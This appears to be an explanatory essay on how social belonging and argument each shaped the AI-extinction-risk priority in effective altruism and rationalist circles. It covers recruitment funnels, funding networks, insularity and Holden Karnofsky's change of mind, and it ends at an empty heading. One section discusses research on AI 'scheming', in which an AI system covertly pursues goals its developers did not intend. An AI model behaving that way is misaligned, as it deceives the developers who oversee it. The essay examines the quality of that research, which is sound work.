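# How identity and social belonging shape the priorities of communities organised around AI existential risk

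## The communities that formed around AI extinction risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Much of the organised work on it grew out of the overlapping effective altruism and rationalist communities and the nonprofits their members founded. People in these groups write on the same forums and meet at the same conferences, and some of them share houses. These ties raise the question of how much their priorities come from their social circle rather than from the evidence they set out to follow.

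### The groups and how they overlap

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and to act on them. Its characteristic activity is cause prioritisation, comparing problems to decide which should get additional money or work. EAs usually ask how large a problem is, how much extra resources would help solve it, and how few resources other people already devote to it. They therefore judge a charity that hands out malaria nets and a laboratory that studies deception in AI systems by the same criteria. Many EAs also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermism makes reducing extinction risk a higher priority, because extinction would prevent all the lives that might have come later.

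*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) uses 2019 survey data to describe the effective altruism community as mostly male, white, non-religious, left of centre and aged between 25 and 34. More than 90 per cent of members had a degree.

The rationalist community formed around the website LessWrong and related blogs. Its members try to reason better, with special attention to probability and cognitive biases, and they were early to worry about AI. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky created LessWrong and is still the community's best-known figure. Rationalists and EAs are separate groups that share many members. In a small 2024 sample of LessWrong readers, 26 per cent counted themselves members of EA, 31 per cent answered "sorta", and 43 per cent said no.

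The AI safety community is the wider set of people and organisations, many with roots in the two movements, who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. It includes nonprofits, university groups, government institutes and the safety staff of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the community had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Of the 70 technical research groups it lists, 45 started in 2022 or later, and four company teams account for 90 of the 645 technical workers. The count is rough, since it omits academics who do similar work under another name and includes a few bodies, such as the AI Now Institute, that most people would place in a different camp.

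That other camp, the AI ethics community, consists of researchers and advocates who focus on documented harms of present AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse. Some of them see talk of extinction as a distraction.

The newest groups are protest groups. The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 to press for an internationally agreed halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems. Activists formed Stop AI in Oakland in 2024. It wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, and police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Campaigners and company safety staff may agree about the danger and still have a very low opinion of each other's response to it. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, the physicist Max Tegmark divides the whole community into two camps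 and labels one of them "Race to superintelligence 'safely'". One reader replied that they had stopped thinking of themselves as an EA because EA was in that camp.

### How the communities formed

The oldest of the organisations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. The blog Overcoming Bias followed in 2006 and LessWrong in 2009. Other people were arriving at related ideas from different directions. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked in finance and could not find good data on charities, set up GiveWell to produce it. In 2008 three utilitarians opened a discussion forum called Felicifia. *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, by Anthis, who came to the movement through Felicifia, lists these as distinct groups. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, Felicifia's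 users included the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who later became a cryptocurrency billionaire.

Ord started with charitable giving, not AI. He worked out that a professor who kept living like a student could give away enough to cure about 42,000 people of blindness. In November 2009 he, MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can for people willing to pledge part of their income, and within a year 64 people had joined. MacAskill and Ben Todd added 80,000 Hours, a careers advice project, in February 2011. Later that year the two projects needed an umbrella charity, and 17 people voted on a name, choosing the Centre for Effective Altruism. The organisers had also wanted a word for the kind of person then called a "super-hardcore do-gooder". They did not expect the public to hear the new name much, but it became the label for the whole movement.

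AI gradually became a higher priority in EA. In 2013, staff from MIRI, GiveWell, 80,000 Hours and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches rationalist techniques, spent a week together at the first EA Summit in the San Francisco Bay Area. Of the 813 members who answered the first EA survey in 2014, 71 per cent supported work on global poverty, and 54 per cent selected at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk". That year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of AI that exceeds human ability.

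Funding also shifted. Taillandier and colleagues trace the change through Karnofsky, who in 2011 declined to recommend a grant to MIRI because, although he agreed with many of its views, few experts endorsed it. By 2015 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder that grew out of GiveWell, and he had changed his mind. Bostrom's book and an open letter on AI had persuaded him that no established field held the relevant expertise, so the lack of expert endorsement no longer mattered much. Readers may disagree about whether a good argument convinced him or he followed a social circle that had already changed its mind.

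Early EAs promoted "earning to give", which means taking a high salary and donating much of it. Once billionaires had committed money, talent looked scarcer than funding, and from about 2015 EA's central organisations encouraged people to work on problems directly instead. In the 2019 survey, 22 per cent of EAs reported that they had switched from another cause to the long-term future or existential risk since joining. By 2022, according to the EA Forum figures, that area received 34.3 per cent of EA funding.

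Bankman-Fried had taken up earning to give, built the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and become one of the movement's most admired members and a major donor through the FTX Foundation. In November 2022 the exchange went bankrupt, the foundation shut down, and projects lost grants they had counted on. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. For many members the damage was personal as well as financial, because he had been one of them and outsiders now associated the movement with him.

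AI risk, which had been a concern of a few thousand people on some forums, became a far more prominent public issue in the same period. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy nonprofit, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it. In 2025 two former members of the US Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, formed Public First Action to campaign for AI safeguards. Its allied committees support candidates from both parties. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics increasingly shapes which risks governments and firms prioritise.

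### Ideas from social science

Social identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group. It is why a nurse may feel insulted when a newspaper columnist attacks nurses in general. Collective identity is the sense, shared by members of a movement, of who they are, what they want and who stands outside. Neighbours who fight a new road acquire one when they give themselves a name and begin to argue about whether a man with shares in the building firm can really be a member.

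Members of a group can come to share a view through selection or socialisation. Suppose the members of a cycling club want more money spent on cycle lanes than their neighbours do. In selection, people who already cared about cycle lanes joined and those who didn't care drifted off, so nobody changed their mind. In socialisation, people joined for company on Sunday mornings and came to care about cycle lanes because they belonged to the club. Socialisation need not be irrational. One new member may adopt the club's opinion to fit in, while another may hear the accident figures from fellow riders and find them convincing.

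Goal displacement happens when an organisation's means, such as recruiting or keeping members, replace its stated goal. The sociologist Robert Michels described it in 1911 among European socialist parties, whose leaders had come to care more about the party's survival than about the revolution it was meant to bring about. In 1940 Robert Merton described a similar pattern in bureaucracies, where officials follow a rule so faithfully that they forget its purpose. The idea matters here because AI safety organisations do a great deal of field-building, which means recruiting, training, funding and connecting people to work on a problem rather than working on it directly. Field-building may be the best use of their time, but goal displacement would look the same from outside.

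Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson argued in 1961 that people stay in organisations for three kinds of reward. Material rewards are money and things worth money. Solidary rewards are social, such as friendship, status and the pleasure of being included. Purposive rewards are the satisfaction of serving a cause. A food bank may pay its manager, provide company for a retired volunteer, and give both the satisfaction of feeding people. The mix affects how a group behaves. If members come mainly for the company, the group can change its official aim without losing many of them, but a group that offers only purposive rewards has little to keep members once they stop believing in the aim.

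### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Suppose a woman believes that smoking causes lung cancer because her parents, both oncologists, raised her to believe it. Her upbringing fully explains the belief, and the belief is true. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim merely because of its origin. Proof that every EA picked up the fear of AI from a friend would not change how dangerous AI is. Equally, an excellent argument for worrying about AI does not show that people worry because of that argument.

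The origins of a belief do matter when deciding how much weight to give the fact that other people hold it. If 200 people each examined the case for AI risk and came away alarmed, an outsider has some reason to take notice. If one persuasive writer convinced the first ten and the other 190 went along with their friends, the outsider has heard one opinion repeated many times. A group that drove out every doubter would be confident whether or not the danger was real, so an outsider could learn nothing from its confidence and would have to judge the arguments instead.

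Disbelief has social causes too. Taillandier and colleagues quote a computer science professor who stayed away from AI safety because he expected to lose the funding that supported his students. They also spoke to a graduate student who had resisted the case for AI safety because it clashed with what he knew of machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, which asks how to value people who do not yet exist. These cases are the opposite of what a crude sociological account would predict, since social pressure kept the professor out of the field and an argument brought the student in. Two interviews cannot show how common such cases are.

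People's priorities also depend on more than their beliefs. Someone may think extinction quite plausible and still work on malaria because she trained as a doctor or prefers a surer result. Belonging to a community could therefore change what people do for a living without changing what they think is true.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Ethnographers spend months or years alongside a group. They can notice things that members would never report, such as which doubts people voice only in private, but each sees only a few places from a single point of view and cannot tell how common a pattern is. Interviewers reach more people and hear their reasons in their own words. Taillandier and colleagues drew on some sixty interviews for their account of AI safety, and a researcher at Open Philanthropy told them of "a little bit of a disconnect" between leaders drawn to existential risk and the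 rest of the movement. But people are bad at identifying the social causes of their own opinions, and hardly anyone tells an interviewer that they believe something because their housemates do.

Studies of documents and co-authorship networks avoid that problem because they don't rely on people's memory or candour. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* covers 3,555 research papers from AI safety and AI ethics. Ethics papers focus on injustice and tangible harms, safety papers focus on anticipated harms, and both discuss concerns about transparency and weak governance. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship and found that over 80 per cent of collaborations stay inside one of the two fields. This is good evidence that the fields are separate but much weaker evidence of why, because people who work on the same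 problem have ordinary reasons to write papers together.

Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the 2024 EA Survey, in which about 70 per cent of some 1,850 respondents rated AI risks a top or near-top priority. About as many gave global health and poverty that rating. Respondents' engagement with EA predicted their priorities far better than their demographics did, and highly engaged respondents rated AI higher. Socialisation would produce this pattern, but so would selection if people who care about AI find more in EA to keep them there, and a single survey cannot distinguish between the two.

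Survey results also depend on who answers. The software company AE Studio reported in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* that active EAs were lukewarm about longtermism. A commenter disputed this, citing EA Survey data in which longtermist causes did well among more than 500 employees of EA organisations and 800 people doing direct work. AE Studio had suggested that its own sample was more engaged, but the commenter pointed out that the EA Survey had reached a larger number of highly engaged people.

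Experiments are the best way to establish a cause. Researchers randomly assign people to different conditions, so any later difference between the groups must come from the condition or from chance. This works well for studying the public. For example, researchers can show some people a warning about extinction and others something else, then ask both groups how much they worry about biased algorithms. This directly tests crowding out, in which more attention or money for one problem causes less for another. Experiments are poorly suited to studying community members, because researchers can't randomly assign people to spend years in a community, such as a group house in Berkeley.

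## The view that a shared culture produces the priority on AI risk

People who think the community's culture produces its priorities have to argue from observation, since nobody can run an experiment to test this. They describe a student who joins a university group because its members are clever and kind and want to do good. The reading list, the careers adviser, the conference and the grant application all lead to AI. Within a few years, the student and most of the student's friends work on AI risk. Nobody has lied, and the student sincerely finds the arguments convincing. But many people elsewhere have met the same arguments and not changed course, so they conclude that the arguments alone don't explain the student's choice.

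### Four sites of a shared culture

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues develop this view in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They describe an "AI safety epistemic community" of people who share values and methods for producing knowledge. Ahmed had noticed the group at AI events while she was a graduate student at Berkeley. The project began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's money looked likely to give an already tight-knit community much more influence. In Hendrix's interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed recalls people in EA-branded clothes who said, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." Clark and Wilson would call that a solidary reward. The remark supports the view only in part, because these people enjoyed the community without adopting all of its beliefs.

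The announcement of a talk by Ahmed at CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, lists four sites where community-building and knowledge production reinforce each other: online forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

On forums such as LessWrong, members post ideas and quickly get detailed criticism. Members are proud that anyone can post there, because someone influential may well read a stranger's good idea. The AI Alignment Forum is more selective. A writer must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. (Transformer is a publication about AI whose primary funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds many of the groups the article describes.) 80,000 Hours coaches students one to one on their careers. *Effective Altruism and the strategic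 ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023) records that its top recommended careers in 2022 were in AI, biosecurity, forecasting and building the EA movement. A student who follows the advice learns about neglected problems and also gains colleagues who read the same forums.

Forecasters put probabilities and dates on events such as the arrival of human-level AI. This produces knowledge in an ordinary sense, because many forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong. The probability of extinction matters most for priorities, but nobody will ever be able to score that forecast as correct. In *EA Safety*, Venkatesh Rao (2026) complains that members are good at expressing uncertainty within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. Someone may lower an estimate from 80 per cent to 60 per cent without asking whether the framework leaves out something important. Rao is a blogger with many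 friends in the community, and he offers this as an impression, without data.

One forecasting exercise gives the complaint some support. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, discuss the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and people with strong forecasting records estimated the probabilities of various catastrophes. The participants who were most and least concerned about AI disagreed widely about extinction, but agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. Different expectations about the next few years therefore explain little of the difference in their fears. Culture could explain some of the rest, but so could honest disagreement about an argument that nobody can check yet.

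Forecasters also depend on each other's loyalty. After three people left one organisation to found a startup, casebash wrote in *casebash's Shortform* that forecasting groups should be more careful about whom they hire. casebash wanted these groups to employ people with a range of views to counter bias, but thought that using knowledge gained there to profit from the AI boom greatly damaged trust. However, an employer who wants to avoid such departures has a reason to prefer people who already worry about AI, and hiring on that basis makes the forecasts less independent of the community's opinion.

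Research creates social ties through apprenticeship. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs newcomers with mentors, and Transformer reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years. Trainees leave with research results and a mentor who can recommend them for their next job. But some researchers take part without joining a community. Ahmed told Hendrix about computer science professors who used grants from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund to buy themselves out of a term's teaching and saw the money as just another grant.

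Prize competitions pay people to think about a question, and they can reach someone who would never have applied for a job in the field. They also let the judges decide what counts as a good answer. Gleiberman describes the Eon Essay Contest, which offered students up to $15,000 for a short essay on *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk, and gave a free copy to entrants who asked. Nick Beckstead, then a doctoral student, won a contest that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2011. His entry was an extract from work that became a founding text of longtermism. By 2022 Beckstead was running the Future Fund, and he announced a prize on its behalf. That prize is harder to reconcile with the cultural view, because it offered money to people who could change the fund's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

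Most of these practices also exist in fields that few people suspect of groupthink. Mathematicians, for example, have forums, prizes and doctoral supervisors, and they guess when conjectures will be settled. Ahmed and colleagues studied only one community in depth, so they can't say whether its culture binds people more tightly than that of the AI ethics community, or how many members would have worked on AI anyway. Ahmed's evidence about disclosure is more distinctive. Ahmed told Hendrix that forum users have sometimes suggested leaving out or playing down a project's connection to EA, whereas researchers who take money from, say, the tobacco industry have to declare it. A habit of hiding affiliations would be a problem whoever pointed it out, though Ahmed isn't a neutral observer and in the same interview accused policymakers of giving in to a "manufactured urgency" about AI safety.

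### Two audiences and a funnel

Gleiberman thinks people have played down AI when they talk about EA, though they may also play down the connection when the subject is AI. Gleiberman, then a doctoral student in Antwerp, watched the online community for four years without taking part. The study draws on 4,836 texts from a collection of more than 12,000. Of these, 849 came from the EA Forum, 242 from LessWrong and 106 from Felicifia. The others include organisations' web pages, tax forms, handbooks, podcasts and grant databases, and the blogs of leading members.

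Gleiberman concludes that EA has used the same vocabulary to address two audiences since it began. Public-facing EA promotes giving to charities that help the world's poorest people. Core EA, the version that leaders and committed members discuss among themselves, is about AI and other existential risks. To the public, impartiality means that people matter equally wherever they live. In core EA it also means that they matter equally whenever they live, so the interests of an enormous number of future people count. "Evidence and reason" suggests randomised trials to a newcomer, while a core member may mean a calculation that multiplies a small probability by very high stakes. Because the words stay the same, a recruit can move from one meaning to the other in small steps. Gleiberman calls this a "credibility bridge".

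The Centre for Effective Altruism described the route in its own documents as a funnel, an image borrowed from marketing. It sorted people into an audience, followers, participants, contributors, a core and a leadership. Popular books and talks about malaria nets brought people in at the top, and full-time careers, often in AI, were at the bottom. The Centre called people who lost interest along the way "leakage". In 2018 it was concentrating on the last stage, from contributor to core.

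Some members described this strategy openly in writing, so Gleiberman did not have to infer it. In 2011 a leader of Giving What We Can, writing on Felicifia as Utilitymonster, advised the project that became 80,000 Hours to talk in public about "lives saved" and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the parts of EA unrelated to existential risk mattered only because they brought more people to "the actual plot". Jonas Vollmer, who ran a fundraising group, said it prioritised the long-term future but found it much easier to raise money for poverty charities.

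In *Effective Altruism* (2023), a companion working paper, Gleiberman calls EA a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism, the movement that hopes to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds, which implies a plan from the start. The claim has some support, since Ord was working at Bostrom's institute when he thought of Giving What We Can, and Bostrom helped make its first logo. But the founders did not all agree. Karnofsky of GiveWell at first declined to recommend MIRI and only later changed his mind. The historical claim is also hard to reconcile with the cultural one. If Ord and his friends were already worried about extinction before effective altruism had a name, its culture can't have caused their worry and could only explain why people who joined later worried.

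Gleiberman's method provides limited evidence about those later recruits. Gleiberman interviewed no members, reasoning that the Centre for Effective Altruism coaches them on how to talk to outsiders and that they would be more candid on their own forums. That is a sensible reason, but a document about recruitment can only show what the recruiter hoped for, not what the recruit thought. Gleiberman also found texts by following links from prominent ones, and quotes them rather than counting them, so the most damaging quotations may not be typical. Gleiberman has "no doubt" that everyone involved sincerely believes they are doing good.

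A funnel can also describe honest persuasion. A physics teacher may start with falling apples and end with relativity, but the teacher believes in both, the pupil can check each step, and relativity is on the syllabus. EA's record is mixed by these standards. Utilitymonster advised leaving the last topic undisclosed at the start. Later outreach guides told organisers to mention AI early so that newcomers would not feel they had been subjected to a "bait and switch". The guides suggest that enough people had complained to worry organisers, and that organisers tried to fix the problem.

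Recruits disagree about how it felt to be drawn towards longtermism. One, who came for GiveWell's top charities and took several years to accept longtermism, wrote of having "never felt duped". Jan Kulveit, who now runs a summer school that brings mathematically gifted teenagers into the field, agreed with the focus on the far future but disliked finding it hidden behind talk of malaria nets, and compared this to "a conspiracy or a church". A third wrote that basically all the smart EAs they trusted seemed to accept longtermism, that it seemed well argued, and that "I feel a vague obligation to join in too". This member mentions the trusted people before the argument, and the comment is the clearest sign of social influence in the study.

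Staying near the top of the funnel could be uncomfortable. Gregory Lewis, a long-standing member, wrote in 2016 that EAs who worked on the far future were, with many exceptions, "generally better informed and cleverer than global poverty EAs". Lewis thought that the most involved members favoured AI because they had better access to the reasons for it. He may be right, but a newcomer who reads that the clever people work on AI also has a motive for agreeing that has nothing to do with AI. The funnel also selects people. From about 2017 organisers deliberately sought recruits who were already inclined towards the core ideas, and sceptics dropped out. Selection and socialisation would each produce a core that cares more about AI, which is the pattern in the EA Survey.

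### Signals that are hard to fake

A community that offers jobs and grants has to work out who is sincerely committed. A signal of commitment is hard to fake when it requires more sacrifice than an insincere person would accept. Early effective altruists gave such a signal by living like students and giving their money away. In 2022 Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote that frugality had once been "a hard-to-fake signal of altruism" but no longer worked as one.

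Gleiberman documents that EA funders were paying for members' therapy, personal assistants and retreats, and that the Centre for Effective Altruism had bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, for £14.9 million. In about a year, one 17-year-old received work experience at Bostrom's institute, an internship, a place at a summer school, a university scholarship, a $50,000 fellowship and a grant to leave school early and study for A-levels at the movement's hub in Oxford. That teenager may well have been brilliant and may have thought hard about AI, but they would also have had a lot to lose by changing their mind.

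Members looked for a replacement signal and mostly chose to give to poverty and animal charities again. One suggested large donations to the causes Gleiberman calls public-facing, because it looked suspicious to conclude that the best way to help the world was to pay "already privileged people high salaries". Oliver Habryka, whose team runs LessWrong, said the main reason for EA not to focus entirely on longtermism was that this would break implicit promises to the outside world. Gleiberman treats such remarks as reputation management, though keeping promises is also ordinary decent behaviour.

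The signals are rather weak evidence that culture produces the priority on AI. A donation for malaria nets reassures outsiders and perhaps other members, but it doesn't commit the donor to AI. Giving up a career to work on AI safety is more convincing because it means sacrificing years, but someone who thought AI might kill their children would do the same even if nobody were watching.

### Friends, funders and colleagues

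People who do change career join a small community. Transformer reports that a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area would struggle not to have "a handful of close friends, coworkers, and lovers" in their own office or at one of the leading AI companies. Some only live with, date and talk online to other members of the community. A small, close-knit group of donors with EA ties also funds MATS and many of the other programmes that train researchers.

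METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models, is an example of how the ties connect AI companies, evaluators, government and funders. Its founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies, and it hired people who had worked at Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, another funder. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. When Transformer published its article, Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled these conflicts of interest in good faith.

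Trust also depends on social ties. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that hiring someone he knew was far easier than vetting an applicant who was "literally a random person from the internet". This is understandable for a small employer, but if most employers in a field choose this way, an outsider who doubts the field's assumptions will rarely get the chance to debate them with people who work in it.

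Friends and funders can also shape which research looks worthwhile. Many trainees took up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, said their colleagues had joined in because students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza". However, Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its own interpretability work, so the fashion has not stopped everyone from reconsidering.

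Much of the resulting research never goes through peer review, in which a journal or conference asks independent experts to assess a paper. Researchers instead post it as a preprint or on LessWrong, partly because even a fast conference takes about three months. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a safety nonprofit, told Transformer that a delay that long in frontier AI was comparable to one of years in other fields. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, collected other reasons from safety researchers outside academia. Some fit the critics' charge of insularity, since the researchers said that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, that they were too busy, and that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

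Still, small expert fields are often like this. Academics marry each other often enough to have a name, the "two-body problem", for the difficulty of finding two jobs at one university. Mainstream machine learning researchers also post preprints and complain about peer review, partly because tired reviewers hand the job to chatbots. And for years most academics kept their distance from work on existential risk from AI, which they regarded as fringe. Saphra compared their suspicion to how one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". People whom the universities ignored had to find colleagues and money elsewhere. To that extent, the priority on AI came first and led to the insularity.

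Members also argue that closeness is useful. *aog's Shortform* defends intellectual "scenes", in which people who share a framework can develop ideas that would look odd to outsiders. It describes two influential scenes within AI risk. The first, around MIRI, LessWrong and PauseAI, thinks catastrophe is likely and wants to pause or slow AI development. The second, around Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic, works on technical safety methods for the kinds of AI that companies already build. This split is good evidence against the idea that the community gives its members a complete set of opinions, but weaker evidence against the idea that it gives them the opinion both scenes share, that AI risk deserves this much attention.

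One of the more detailed accounts of the field's insularity comes from Transformer, which is itself part of the field's funding network. Transformer receives money from Coefficient Giving, though this did not prevent it from publishing an article critical of Coefficient Giving's influence.

### Over-reading the results

The most serious charge is that a close-knit group will see what it expects to see. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers lived and worked closely with their animals and badly wanted them to talk. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed videotapes of a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that many of its apparent sentences echoed what its teachers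 had just signed.

Summerfield and colleagues urge people who study scheming to avoid three faults of the ape research: attributing too many human traits to the subject, relying on anecdotes, and working without a clear theory of what would count as success. They add, as a social explanation, that most of the papers on scheming came from a small set of overlapping authors in a community that already expected very powerful AI soon, and that people who sincerely fear it may read an ambiguous result as confirmation. In the passage Transformer quotes, they warn of an "ever-present risk of researcher bias and 'groupthink'".

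The critics were warning about the quality of the evidence in mid-2025, and did not conclude that scheming was impossible or unimportant. They also work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body within the wider AI safety community, so the community had room for people who thought its research too credulous. Reading too much into the evidence could not have created the priority on AI, because members were worried long before any model could scheme. But it could protect that priority from contrary evidence. If researchers count a model's misbehaviour as evidence of danger and its good behaviour as possible concealment, hardly any result will make them less worried. Good behaviour is sometimes concealment, so it matters that somebody with different expectations checks the work.

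Independent checking of alignment research seems to be rare at present. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations properly, so the researchers were not hiding their doubts. The sample is very small, one person coded all of it, and Navaie notes that mainstream AI research has little independent verification either. Both fields would seem lax by the standards of physics, but an error that fits everyone's expectations is more likely to survive in alignment research, where the author, the reviewer and the funder are friends.

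## The view that argument and evidence produced the priority, and the community followed

In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) describes reading a book about the movement and, months later, booking a flight from a diplomatic posting in West Africa to its 2017 conference in California. Olvera had been bewildered by how little people cared about the global poor, and the movement's way of thinking felt like "a missing puzzle piece". In this account, the argument came before the friends. Many members think the priority on AI arose in the same way. They argue that anyone who compares the world's problems carefully will find extinction risk near the top, and that the community consists of people who did so and then found each other. Recruitment may have brought them to the argument sooner, but in their view they accepted it because it was good.

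### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The comparison rests on three factors, which match the questions EAs usually ask: importance (how big the problem is), tractability (how much extra resources would help) and neglectedness (how little others already do). 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines them so that they multiply to give the good done by each extra dollar or person:

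good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar)

The fractions are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The percentages cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar. The formula is therefore true by definition, and people disagree only about what numbers to put into it. Here are two invented problems.

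| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving 1% of the problem | 1,000 units | 10,000 units |
| Share solved with 1% more resources | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Cost of 1% more resources | $10 million | $1 million |
| Good done per extra $1 million | 50 units | 500 units |

Problem A might be a well-known disease on which the world spends $1 billion a year, and Problem B a danger that few people study, with a budget of $100 million. Raising A's budget by 1 per cent, or $10 million, solves 0.5 per cent of the problem and does 500 units of good. Raising B's budget by 1 per cent, or $1 million, solves only 0.05 per cent of the problem but also does 500 units of good. An extra $1 million therefore does 500 units of good for B and 50 for A. Progress on B is ten times harder, but B is also ten times as important and ten times as neglected. A donor could work this out without ever having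 met anybody who works on B.

However, this result depends heavily on the estimate for B. If 1 per cent more resources would solve 0.005 per cent of B instead of 0.05 per cent, the two problems tie. A donor funding work on a disease can consult trials and see what earlier spending achieved. Nobody has solved the first few per cent of a problem like AI extinction risk and measured what it cost, so the donor has little evidence for choosing between two estimates that differ tenfold.

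The other factors also require judgement. The importance of preventing extinction depends heavily on whether one counts the people who might live in future centuries, which is a moral question that nobody can settle with a trial. Neglectedness depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. If engineers at technology companies already do $900 million of relevant work on B each year under another name, then 1 per cent more resources costs $10 million and the problems tie again. The donor must also assume that partial progress does some good, which is reasonable for vaccination but doubtful for a problem where nine-tenths of a solution may be worth nothing.

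80,000 Hours also lets people add points for problems that suit them personally. This is sensible advice, but someone whose friends all work on AI will have better contacts in that field, so their friendships can legitimately count in favour of AI even before they consider any argument about extinction.

### How Karnofsky came to fund work he had rejected

Holden Karnofsky left an unusually full record of how he changed his mind. He first heard about AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, from people who would later belong to the EA community. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off (GiveWell, 2010). But he did not think the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, was a strong choice for a donor. In February 2011 he interviewed the institute's staff (Karnofsky, 2011). Taillandier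 and colleagues quote him as saying that his own intuitions "don't matter much because I know so little about artificial intelligence research", so he gave great weight to the lack of expert endorsements.

In May 2012, Karnofsky raised three main objections to the institute's ideas about AI itself in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). First, the institute hoped to design a "Friendly" AI, whose goals would match human values. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from switching one on above 90 per cent, even if 100 brilliant people had checked the theory behind it, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them. Second, he thought the institute had overlooked a safer design. A very powerful AI might be a "tool" that recommends actions, as Google Maps recommends a route to a driver, rather than an "agent" that carries them out. Third, he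 thought the institute's picture of the future was so specific that its theory would probably prove irrelevant.

Karnofsky also criticised the organisation itself, citing its few achievements and the theft of $118,803 in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. Some supporters told him that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction would justify a donation. He rejected this argument and noted that the institute's leading figures did too. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered. This exchange gives some support to the members' own view, since Karnofsky published a long attack on the community's oldest AI organisation on the community's own website, and the organisation's director conceded much of it.

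Karnofsky explained his later reversal in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016). He had assumed that AI experts ignored MIRI because they had strong counterarguments and couldn't be bothered to give them. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in AI and learned that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger.

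When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead Stuart Russell, a prominent AI professor at Berkeley, agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and now thought that agents might be easier to build than tools. Reports from a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico persuaded him that there were no hidden counterarguments.

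The lack of a good rebuttal from AI researchers is weak evidence that none exists if most of them had hardly thought about the danger. Karnofsky made a more modest point. He had treated the experts' silence as strong evidence against MIRI, and he was right to stop doing so once he learned the reasons for it. But that only removed an objection, and he still needed a positive case for spending money.

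### From conviction to grants

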